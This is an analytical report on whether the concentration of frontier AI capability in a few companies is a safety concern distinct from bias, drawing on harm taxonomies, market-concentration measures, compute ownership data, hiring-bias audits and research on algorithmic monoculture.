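# Is the concentration of AI capability in a few companies a safety concern distinct from bias?

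## The two concerns and what would make them distinct

A few companies, called frontier developers, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. Two concerns about these systems recur in research and politics. The first is bias, which means that a model may treat some groups of people worse than others, for instance when it screens job applicants or describes an ethnic minority. The second is concentrated control. If hospitals, armies and governments come to rely on technology that a handful of companies control, the people who run those companies may gain influence over everyone else's affairs. That could be dangerous even if the technology treated everyone alike.

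Writers disagree about how the two concerns relate. Some think concentration is a separate danger from bias. Others see both as a single problem, the unequal distribution of power. Some would leave concentration to competition authorities, and others think AI is safer when few companies control it. Part of this disagreement is verbal, because "harm", "concentration" and "safety" can each mean several things.

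### The harms that come from bias

The standard division of harms from bias into allocative and representational dates from 2017, when Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach presented *The Problem With Bias* at SIGCIS, a conference on the history of computing.

Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds a good, such as a job or a loan, from members of a group. A bank's scoring model does this if it rejects Black applicants whose income and repayment record match those of the white applicants it accepts. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) places such cases mostly in employment, finance and housing. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) adds social services, education and healthcare. It also includes housing advertisements targeted by race, which can leave some people unaware of flats they could have rented.

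Representational harm occurs when a system demeans, stereotypes or erases a group of people. According to Gizmodo's report of a speech by Crawford, Google's image search in 2015 returned almost only men for the word "CEO". The results repeated a stereotype about who runs companies to everyone who saw them, though nobody lost a job or a loan by searching for the word.

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, criticize researchers for using "harm" sometimes for a system's output and sometimes for its effects in the world. They locate the harm in the effects, so a system does representational harm when its output further entrenches a harmful social hierarchy, which gives some people more power, status or resources than others. A model that nobody queries therefore does no representational harm, even if it has learned ugly associations.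 Representational harms include stereotyping, which treats the members of a group as all alike and different from outsiders; demeaning, which disempowers them by marking them as different; and erasure, which denies a difference that matters to people, such as by claiming that bisexuality does not exist.

This definition already includes power, so research on bias does not ignore it. But the hierarchies that Corvi and colleagues mainly have in mind place one social group over another, along lines such as race, gender, age and religion. Concentration concerns the power of a few organisations over more or less everyone else.

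Researchers disagree about how representational and allocative harms are related. In a 2017 keynote, summarised in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), Crawford argued that the biases behind representational harm are at the root of all allocative harm. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) makes the weaker claim that representational harms often lead to allocative ones and can also do damage in their own right. The two also differ in timing. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) describes allocative harm as transactional (a loan is refused on a particular date) and representational harm as a long process that affects beliefs and attitudes.

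*Characteristics of Harmful Text* also distinguishes "capability fairness", which a model lacks when it performs worse for one group without justification, for example by answering questions about that group less accurately. Such a gap in performance is strictly neither of the two harms, but it can lead to both. Below, "bias" includes such gaps.

### Market, capability and power

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of the sales or inputs in a market. Capability concentration is the degree to which a few organisations control the most capable AI systems, released or not. Power concentration is the degree to which a few people can decide matters for many others without checks on their power. The three often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but some hypothetical firms show that they can occur separately.

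A firm could sell 90% of a country's customer-service chatbots while renting the underlying model from another company. It would dominate that market without having any frontier capability. It would also have little power, because its supplier could cut it off and its customers could leave.

A laboratory could have the most capable model in the world and no market share if it used the model only inside the company, a practice known as internal deployment. Its power would depend on what it did with the model and on who could stop it. If inspectors could enter and a court could halt the work, it might not have much power.

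The last firm is a small contractor whose ten-year-old scoring program determines who receives disability benefit in one province, with no appeal. The firm has a negligible share of the software market and its program is far from the frontier, but its owners make decisions that affect many people there, and nobody checks them.

Power is the hardest of the three to define. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, defines it as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. The same piece acknowledges that many AI-driven concentrations of power fall short of an extreme risk, as the benefits contractor does. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a measure with several dimensions, which is a reason to distrust arguments that infer power directly from market share. The *Distribution* section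 of the AI Safety Book, a textbook, treats the distribution of AI's costs and benefits, of access to powerful systems, and of power as separate topics. For example, a country could share the proceeds of AI generously while three people controlled it.

### Distinct, dangerous, or more important?

Arguments about concentration and bias often shift between three questions: whether concentration is distinct from bias, whether it is a safety concern at all, and whether it is more important than bias. Answering one does not settle the others.

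Concentration counts as a safety concern here if it makes large harm from AI more likely or harder to correct. The second condition covers a company that never causes an accident but can still hide a fault because outsiders can't inspect its systems, or refuse to fix it because users have no alternative.

Showing that concentration is dangerous would not show that it is distinct from bias, because bias can also be a safety concern. If every hospital in a country used a diagnostic model that missed heart attacks in women, many women would die because of the model's bias. Conversely, concentration could be distinct from bias without being a safety concern. If its only effect were to make chatbot subscriptions too expensive, it could be left to competition authorities.

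*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) comes close to separating the two concerns by category. It lists bias in hiring or lending among individual and local risks, and power concentration among systemic risks, which can arise without any single AI system behaving badly. That last point is important and will need evidence. The difference in scale is a weaker basis for the distinction because, as the hospital example suggests, a local harm becomes widespread once everyone uses the same model. Grey and Segerie also warn that their categories overlap.

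In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, ranks AI-enabled power concentration among the most pressing issues in the world. The experts surveyed by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put power centralization among the five most severe risks. Neither ranking shows whether the concern is distinct from bias, because a problem can be more serious than bias and still have the same cause. Partnership on AI does address distinctness in *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences*, where it stresses that bias and discrimination are not the only harms automated decisions can do, a claim that does not rank those harms.

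### Three tests

None of the works named so far contains a test for when two harms of this sort are distinct. The three tests below are this report's own, and the only reason to accept them is their usefulness.

1. Can each harm occur without the other?
2. Do the two have different causes?
3. Does the remedy for one leave the other in place?

The first test is easy to pass, even for two things that can share a cause. Fever and rash pass because each can occur alone, yet in a patient with measles, one virus causes both. Passing shows that two concepts differ, but it is only weak evidence that the things they describe are separate in practice.

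Most of the disagreement is about the second test. People who think bias and concentration are one problem of power are making a claim about causes, and refuting it takes evidence about how biased models and dominant companies actually arise, not imagined cases. One harm can also cause the other. If concentration produces some bias but not all of it, the answer to the second test is "partly".

The third test matters most to anyone who has to write a law or run a company. If a thorough cure for bias would leave concentration unchanged, somebody has to deal with concentration separately, whatever its deeper origins. For example, after criticism in 2015, Google reworked its image search algorithm and the results for "CEO" became more balanced, but Google had as much control of its search engine as before. A sceptic can reply that this remedy was shallow. Crawford, in a podcast from Microsoft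 Research (2018), said there is no quick technical fix to bias, and if the proper remedy includes giving affected people a say over the systems, it may well address concentration too. The result of the third test therefore depends on the remedy, so anyone who relies on the test has to specify which remedy they mean.

The tests can be tried on representational and allocative harm, which researchers already treat as distinct. The pair passes the first test, since the image search withheld nothing and a loan model can refuse people without describing anyone. It probably passes the third, because rebalancing pictures of executives will not change a bank's scoring model. It fails the second if Crawford is right about the root of allocative harm. Researchers still distinguish the two harms and measure them separately. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of ethics evaluations, counts 104 measures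 for representational harm and 198 for allocative harm. A shared cause, then, has not been enough to make people in this field merge the two, and anyone who would merge bias with concentration because they share a root needs to explain why that case is different.

### Two imagined cases

For the first test it is useful to have both extremes at hand.

In the first case, one company holds the only advanced AI model, and no other organisation can build anything close to it. The model is perfectly fair. It doesn't demean, stereotype or erase anyone, it withholds nothing unfairly, and it works equally well for every group. The company alone decides what the model will do, who may use it and when to change it.

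In the second case, a thousand companies each have a model of middling capability, and each model is biased in a different way. One gives lower scores to applicants with foreign names, another misinterprets regional accents, and a third describes nurses as women and surgeons as men. No company is big enough to impose anything on many people. Someone treated badly by one company's model can go to another company and may be treated better there, though switching takes time and can be frustrating.

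If the first case contains a danger, concentration can do harm without bias. The second case plainly contains a wrong, so bias can do harm without concentration. The cases show only that these harms are possible, not how likely they are. The first case is also open to an objection, because the model is fair today but the company can retrain it tomorrow. On one reading, the danger was there all along, in the company's freedom to retrain the model. On another, the danger is simply future bias, and concentration matters only because it could lead to that bias. The second reading fails because the imagined company could do something terrible to everyone equally.

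### How the MIT AI Risk Repository files the two

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), the most complete attempt to classify AI risks, puts bias and concentration in separate categories. It collected risks from published classifications, coded them as their original authors had presented them, and sorted them into seven domains with 24 subdomains. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the current version contains more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks.

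| Subdomain | Domain | Core of the definition | Share of source documents that cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Discrimination and toxicity | Unequal treatment by AI, often by race or gender, with unfair outcomes and representation | 63% |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | Discrimination and toxicity | Accuracy and effectiveness that depend on group membership | 17% |
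| 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | Socioeconomic and environmental | AI-driven concentration of power and resources in certain entities or groups | 41% |

The percentages come from Slattery and colleagues' count over 65 documents. They show how often lists of AI risks mention each item, not how serious it is. Subdomain 1.1 covers both allocative and representational harm, and 1.3 is close to what *Characteristics of Harmful Text* calls capability fairness. The thousand biased companies would go under 1.1 and 1.3, and the single fair company under 6.1.

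This is weaker support for distinctness than it looks because, as Saeri and colleagues point out, the coders put each risk into the one domain that fitted it best and did not treat the domains as mutually exclusive. The longer descriptions by Slattery and colleagues are more informative because they mention causes. Slattery and colleagues trace discrimination to human stereotypes that enter a system through its data and design, and centralization to the computing power, expertise, money and data that advanced AI requires. These causes differ, but in the entry on centralization they also warn that if a few entities control AI, its instructions and data could reflect those entities' narrow perspectives, which would make concentration a cause of bias.

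The classification also doesn't settle whether concentration is a safety matter. Concentration is in subdomain 6.1, alongside unemployment and environmental harm, while a separate seventh domain is called "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That domain mostly covers what AI systems themselves do or fail to do. It would not include a company that used a flawless model to dominate a country, even though the company would cause large harm that is hard to correct.

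The definition of 6.1 also combines two issues that need separating. It begins with the concentration of power and resources, which is largely about control, and ends with "inequitable distribution of benefits and increased societal inequality", which is about who gains and is close to allocative harm. If the single company sold its fair model at a price only rich countries could pay, that would fall under 6.1 even if governments supervised the company's every decision, and some would call it a plain case of unfair withholding. The imagined company must therefore be fair in its terms of access as well as in its outputs, or the example contains the harm it is meant to exclude. Because the definition covers both issues, counts and ratings attached to 6.1, including the expert survey's, mix worry about control with worry about inequality, in proportions that nobody has measured.

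## How few companies hold frontier AI capability, and why

Several frontier developers compete with each other, some rent their computers from larger firms, and nearly all depend on a few chip designers, so no real company is in the position of the imagined monopolist. How concentrated the industry looks depends on which of these layers one measures and how.

### Two measures of concentration

The concentration ratio is the combined market share of the largest firms, usually the top four. If ten firms have 10% each, the four-firm ratio is 40%. The ratio is easy to understand, but it ignores how the largest firms divide that share. It is 100% when four firms each have a quarter of the market, and also when one firm has 85% and three others have 5% each.

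The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) corrects for this by squaring each firm's percentage share before adding them up, so that large firms count for much more than small ones. The two markets above come out as follows:

- Four unequal firms: 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000
- Ten equal firms: 10 × 10² = 1,000

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so the first market is about as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal-sized firms.

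In the 2023 US merger guidelines, the Justice Department calls a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, roughly the score of a market with five or six equal firms. Under the more lenient 2010 guidelines, a merger was presumed illegal only if it left the index above 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The market with four unequal firms is above both thresholds, and the market with ten equal firms is below both.

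Under the 2023 guidelines, a merger must also raise the index by more than 100 points to be presumed illegal. When two firms merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares. If the firms with 20% and 10% merged, it would rise by 400 to 3,400, and the authorities would presume the merger illegal. A merger between two of the ten equal firms would raise it by 200, but only to 1,200, so they would not presume that merger illegal. These thresholds are for judging mergers, so a company that comes to dominate by training a better model doesn't trigger them.

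### Chips and computing power

Frontier models run on specialised chips, mostly the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia designs. The biggest buyers are the "hyperscalers", companies such as Microsoft and Amazon that run data centres on the largest scale. They use some of the chips themselves and rent out the rest through their cloud businesses.

Google is the main exception to the dependence on Nvidia. According to *Who owns the world's compute?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, Google holds about 25% of all the AI computing power ("compute") sold since 2022. Around three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself, so those chips make up nearly a fifth of the world total. The other hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia, but Nvidia also depends on them. Nvidia disclosures used in Epoch AI's estimates show that four or five customers accounted for about half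 of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. With so few firms on either side of the market, it isn't obvious which side has more bargaining power.

Ownership of the chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The exact share is uncertain because the data do not cover every owner. Epoch AI's newsletter gave lower, rounder figures that also show a rise, from about 60% to about two thirds.

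Although five firms own 71% of the world's compute, its HHI is probably below the level that the merger guidelines call highly concentrated, unless a few owners also hold most of the other 29%. If Google has 25% and the other four firms split 46% equally, Google contributes 625 points and the others about 530 between them, for a total near 1,150. A less equal split would raise the total, but the five firms can't contribute more than about 1,700 as long as none of the four owns more than Google.

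That result offers little reassurance, because the index greatly overstates how many suppliers are available to a start-up that needs a very large cluster on one contract. The world total includes chips in China that an American developer is unlikely to rent, and chips that Google and Meta keep for their own products.

Companies also don't always own the chips they use. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, depend almost entirely on the hyperscalers for compute. Both are reportedly interested in owning some chips, and Epoch AI describes a plan by Anthropic to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) already lists xAI as an owner. OpenAI and Anthropic are thus somewhat like the imagined chatbot seller that rented its model from a supplier, except that they rent hardware, and one of their suppliers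 is a direct competitor.

Who uses the compute is harder to find out than who owns it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates compute use for five of the top frontier developers. According to Epoch AI, most of the world's AI compute is probably used outside the top laboratories, which leaves many chips on which others could in principle train large models. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and Epoch expects the top laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as total production, and spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

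### Models, users and revenue

Neither measure works well for frontier models, because firms don't divide capability among themselves, and an improvement to one company's model doesn't make the others' models worse. A more natural measure of capability concentration is the number of companies within a few months of the best model. That number depends on how many months one allows, and outsiders can only count the models they know about.

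Revenue can be used to measure market share, but the available figures are rough. An unnamed source told Reuters in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's near $70 billion. The dates are too far apart and the sourcing too thin to say which company was ahead, but neither appears to be close to a monopoly. Adding revenue across layers would count some money more than once. When a customer pays OpenAI, OpenAI pays a cloud company, and the cloud company buys GPUs, all three sellers record some of the same money as revenue.

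AI use also varies with workers' education. In the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, US Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) cited a survey in which 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high-school education or less. These figures concern who benefits from AI and don't depend on how many companies supply it.

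### Why there are so few

Training a model is mostly a fixed cost, which a developer pays once regardless of how many people use the model. If training costs $1 billion, a developer with 10 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while one with 100 million has to recover only $10. The larger firm can charge less, or charge the same and spend the difference on its next model. Drawing on *Concentrating Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, Barr adds that data and model improvements bring economies of scale and economies of scope, where one asset can serve several products.

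Ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy, but every answer an AI model gives uses chips and electricity, so a developer that doubles its customers needs much more of both. This weakens the advantage of size but makes hardware more valuable. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. In a shortage, firms that already own chips or have signed long contracts for them are in a much better position than newcomers. Firms that have already secured electricity have a similar advantage, since a new data centre cannot run without it.

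Keeping up is also expensive. Epoch AI found that the hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. They are also increasingly borrowing. Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger 'Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales'* reports that Barr, speaking in Milan on 16 November 2026, expected the seven largest AI firms to have more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets by the end of the year. Companies with weaker credit that depend on outside funding have faced significantly higher capital costs. A challenger may therefore have to pay more than the incumbents for both capital and chips.

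Many challengers have raised money from the incumbents. Hyperscalers and GPU makers have invested more than $100 billion in language model developers and cloud start-ups. Barr calls this "circular financing" because the recipients use the money to rent or buy compute from their investors. The sums are small relative to the investors' balance sheets but critical to the recipients.

In a January 2025 report, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission studied three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies gained equity, rights to a share of revenue and some consultation or control rights, and the developers committed to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff were concerned that developers might find it hard to switch cloud providers, and that the cloud companies could see sensitive technical and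 business information that their rivals could not. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority warned in 2024 that such partnerships could reinforce the market power of already strong firms.

These ties affect the two kinds of concentration differently. Without the cloud companies' money, OpenAI and Anthropic might never have reached the frontier. The investments have probably spread capability across more companies while making some of those companies dependent on others, and a count of frontier developers doesn't measure that dependence.

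A crash could then remove some of the entrants. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like those of the railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. This is plausible because an investor can write off a stake that it considers small, and the start-up that depended on that money may have to sell itself. Barr is less worried about direct losses, because debt still finances only a limited part of the boom, and he acknowledges that there may be no bust.

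### When AI does the research

Another cause of concentration is that AI is a tool for developing AI, so the company with the best model may also have the best means of building the next one. Older industries have no close parallel to this. Barr thinks it already "seems to be driving ever-greater concentration of market power", and that the industry leaders' advantage may prove unprecedented.

When AI speeds up AI research, the leading company's advantage in capability can grow, even though the speedup does not by itself lengthen its lead in time. Suppose two companies follow the same path of progress, one four months behind the other. If capability, on some suitable scale, doubles every twelve months, the follower is always at about 79% of the leader's level. If AI speeds up research at both companies so that capability doubles every two months, the follower still reaches each point four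 months after the leader, but is at only 25% of the leader's level.

The lead itself grows only if the leader has something the follower will still lack four months later, such as more chips or a better research model that it does not sell. More capable models bring in revenue that a company can spend on more chips, and it can keep its best model for internal use. But if the leader sells that model, rivals can use it for their own research, and the leader loses part of its advantage.

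Direct evidence on the size of the feedback is scarce. In an index published in September 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Humans supervised the work, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings are accurate, they measure how much of the work Claude leads, not how much faster the work goes. If Claude led a quarter of the tasks but people still had to wait for chips to run the experiments, progress might barely accelerate. The rise is steep enough to take the mechanism seriously, but one company's rating of its own research can't show that the leading companies are widening their lead.

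### Evidence that the lead is not secure

Among publicly released models, the leader has not clearly stayed ahead, and the followers have not clearly fallen further behind. One would expect both if frontier capability were becoming entrenched.

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. The gap is slightly wider than when Epoch last measured it, in October 2025, which gives some support to the view that capability is concentrated. Still, four months is a short lag for a product that costs so much to develop. Open weights may not disperse power, however, because few organisations have the compute to run a model for millions of people.

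The same organisation counted 17 changes of the capability lead from February 2024 through June 2026, roughly one every seven weeks. This count overstates the rivalry between companies if it includes cases where a company's new model displaced its own previous one. Even if the lead changed companies every time, it could have passed among the same three or four. Frequent changes are therefore good evidence that no single company is entrenched, but weak evidence that a small group isn't. Judging that would require knowing how often a new company reaches the frontier.

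This competition should lower the price of any given level of capability within months of its first appearance. Once an open-weight model matches a closed model released months earlier, any firm with enough chips can offer it, and the closed model's developer can no longer charge much more than its model costs to run. In a November 2026 speech reported in ANI's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*, Barr said that "vigorous competition" had so far kept access to AI fairly broad, and that smaller businesses could meet many of their needs with less advanced models.

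A few companies can still control the newest models even when older ones are cheap to use. A bakery that wants help with its accounts can use last year's model, but a government that needs to find flaws in its software before an attacker does may need the best model in existence, and far fewer companies supply models at that level. Falling prices also depend on the supply of compute. If demand for tokens keeps growing faster than that supply, even old models could become more expensive to run.

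The larger weakness of all this evidence is that it covers only released models. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, uses it internally and releases it in July. An open-weight developer finishes and releases an equally capable model in November. The lag between release dates is four months, but the real lag is ten. If the follower holds its model back instead, release dates can overstate the lag. Nobody can calculate the real lag without knowing how long each company waits. The delay also probably varies by model, since a company has most reason to hold back a model that is unusually dangerous or unusually useful for its own research. The lead in released models could therefore stay short while the lead in finished models, which is the one that matters for capability concentration, grew.

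### Barr's warning

In his November speech at Yale University, Barr described two futures without predicting either. If AI companies go on competing, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", as Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) quoted him, with the gains widely shared, much as happened with the internet. If a few companies win, their owners would collect most of the returns, and large businesses could afford to keep investing in advanced AI while smaller ones lost market share. He said this second outcome would reduce labour's share of income and increase market concentration and inequality, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Urges Preparation For Possible 'Serious Short-Term Disruptions' In Labor Market*.

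Barr pointed to the decline in labour's share of US national income. From April to June 2026 the share was 52.8%, the smallest on record, after decades between 60% and 65%. AI can't be responsible for most of the decline, because it began in 2001, and Barr said that measurement problems account for part of it. The decline became especially steep over the past year, which fits his concern but does not establish the cause. He also said that AI has displaced relatively few workers so far.

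The danger in this scenario comes from unequal gains from AI rather than from control over it. Governments could reduce that danger by taxing those who gain most and spending the revenue on everyone else, but this would leave the same few companies in control of the most capable models.

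## How bias arises, and how reliance on a few models spreads it

A fault in a widely used model reaches everyone who relies on it, so concentration can spread one company's bias across a whole society. Starting with a single model helps separate the harm caused by the bias from the harm caused by the shared reliance.

### How a model becomes biased

A language model learns to predict text, so it picks up the associations in its training data. If most sentences about nurses in that data use "she", the model will tend to use "she" for nurses too. Some writers would trace this bias further back, to the unequal power that shaped the texts.

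Bias can come from openly abusive training text. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also lists implicitly biased wording, slanted framing and scarcity as sources. A model trained on little writing from a culture has little information to draw on when someone asks about it. Developers also filter the data for quality, and the filters can shift it away from what members of a group write about themselves and towards what misinformed outsiders write about them.

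Labels can leave people out. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) gives the example of image labels that omit non-binary gender identities. A model trained to choose between "man" and "woman" can't give a third answer, no matter how many photographs developers train it on. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, can make the model represent all members of a group as alike.

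Models that select people often learn from an employer's earlier choices. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked at pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database, so an applicant who played like the current staff got a high score. If most of the staff are white and styles of play differ slightly between groups for reasons unrelated to the job, the model can favour white applicants without any information about race.

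Bias can also first appear when people use a model. A model that answers other users politely can give condescending answers to prompts in a non-standard dialect, and a test written entirely in standard English would miss this.

### What recent audits found

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) examined how the wording of a job advertisement changes a model's judgement of candidates. It tested six open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, which played recruiters in some experiments and job-seekers in others. Advertisements in "agentic" language, which stresses ambition and independence, lowered the recruiters' scores for women, with an effect size of 0.31 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation). "Communal" language, which stresses cooperation, partly reversed the penalty. Language that hinted at excluding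 people lowered the scores of non-white candidates much more, with effect sizes from 0.65 to 0.76. It also made the models less likely to express interest in the job when they played non-white job-seekers.

In these experiments, most of the effect came from an explicit label for the candidate's race or gender. Many real applications have no such label, so the effects in actual hiring could be smaller.

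*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found much smaller gaps, and their direction changed over time. It ran more than 24,000 paired job postings through each of 14 models and compared candidates' success rates by race and gender. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white candidates by 2.12 percentage points, a 2024 model favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points, and a 2026 model showed no racial gap. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while the models from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gender gap.

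The two audits tested different models with different materials, so they don't contradict each other, but together they show how hard it is to summarize "the bias of AI" in one number. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that the audit instrument can affect results about as much as the demographic bias it is meant to measure. A company may therefore be able to get a result that shows little bias by choosing which test to use.

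Representational harm is harder to count, because researchers first have to recognise it. *Going PLACES* (2026) recruited people in the Global South to look for failures in text-to-image models. Participants from Karnataka and Punjab found that the models depicted child labour when the prompt gave no reason to. Other images showed poverty although the prompt described someone well off. The models also replaced local concepts with the nearest Western equivalent, an error that an auditor from elsewhere might not notice. This kind of search finds failures that a standard test would miss, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter them.

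*LLM Harms* (2025), a taxonomy, cites an audit in which 17% of answers to questions about assistive technology contained infantilising language, and another in which models misread African-American Vernacular English 22% more often than standard American English. These figures are second-hand and come from different models, so they are better evidence that such bias is common than of its current extent.

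*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* also measured associations between words and gender inside the models and found large gaps, of 1.01 to 1.45 standard deviations, though a learned association does not in itself cause harm.

### What debiasing achieves

Developers can reduce bias by changing the training data, penalising unequal results during training, or correcting the finished model. The change in OpenAI's models suggests that a gap of two percentage points need not be permanent. But the audit can't show whether deliberate debiasing caused the change, and the 2024 model went past equal treatment to a small preference for Black candidates.

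The pymetrics data show more clearly where debiasing fails. The company tried to debias every model it built. Researchers it funded inspected seven of the models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. In US employment law, adverse impact means roughly that a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most favoured group's, by a margin too large to attribute to chance. Across all applications, the pymetrics models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above the 0.8 threshold.

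Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately. After correcting for the number of positions tested, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions. Those positions received about a quarter of all Black applicants' applications. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed.

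Such gaps can cancel out in an average. An algorithm that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses might still recommend equal numbers of men and women overall. New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, but its guidance appears to let auditors combine data from many employers, which would hide the disparities that Bommasani and colleagues found.

Pymetrics' debiasing may have helped a good deal, since nobody knows how large the disparities would have been without it. It seems to have reduced the overall gap, which the company measured and reported, but left many gaps in individual positions. Fixes for language models have a similar weakness. *LLM Harms* reports that corrections designed for English can worsen stereotypes in languages with little training data. It also reports that in one analysis, bias fell as models grew but rose again after developers trained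 them to follow instructions.

### Why a better algorithm can produce worse decisions

Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models, adds a problem beyond the faults of individual models. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used a theoretical model to show that monoculture can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces and nobody belongs to a disadvantaged group.

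In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or buy a ranking from a vendor. The two recruiters make independent mistakes, while the vendor gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Both methods can put candidates in the wrong order. For a recruiter, each extra pair in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely. For the algorithm, it makes the ranking 0.46 times as likely, so the algorithm is slightly more accurate. It puts the best candidate first 60% of the time and a recruiter does so 57% of the time. The average value of each hire is then as follows:

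| Method used by both firms | First firm to hire | Second firm to hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own recruiter | 1.43 | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Shared algorithm | 1.47 | 1.00 | 2.47 |

The first firm gains from the more accurate ranking, but the second firm loses more. When the firms share a list, the second firm must take the next candidate on it, even if the list ranks a better one too low. Its own recruiter would assess the candidates independently and sometimes find the good candidate whom the first firm overlooked.

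Both firms will still choose the algorithm. If one of them went back to its recruiter while the other kept the algorithm, the firm that switched would average 1.43 when hiring first and 1.03 when hiring second, for a total of 2.46. It gets 2.47 by keeping the algorithm. Although each firm acts sensibly, both end up worse off than if the algorithm had never existed.

The general proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a recruiter. A firm whose rival uses this algorithm prefers its own recruiter, because an independent ranking is worth having when it hires second. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually becomes indifferent between the two. At that point, both firms would do better if both used recruiters, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. If the algorithm improves slightly more, each firm strictly prefers it, but their combined value is still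 lower than if both used recruiters.

The result depends on two conditions. The firm that picks second must do better with an independent ranking than with a shared one, and a firm must do better when its rival ranks candidates less accurately. Both conditions always hold for the kind of ranking errors in the example. In another standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in one case with 15 candidates the second firm does better by sharing. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, sharing it improves the firms' combined result.

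The losses also tend to be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the firms lose about 4%, and in another, with three firms, the average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the possible loss in a hiring market of this general type and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect hiring quality to collapse, but it does show that firms don't necessarily decide well as a group when each uses the best tool available.

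### When every system fails the same person

Total quality says nothing about who bears the mistakes. Under monoculture the same people may be failed by every system they meet, a tendency known as outcome homogenization. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure it with a ratio:

homogenization = observed share of people failed by every system ÷ share expected if failures were independent

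The expected share is the product of the systems' individual failure rates. A ratio of 1 means failures overlap no more than they would by chance, and higher values mean the systems tend to fail the same people.

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants.

- With independent errors, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so 0.1% are rejected by all three and the ratio is 1.
- With one shared model, whoever is rejected by one employer is rejected by all, so 10% are rejected everywhere and the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.001 = 100.

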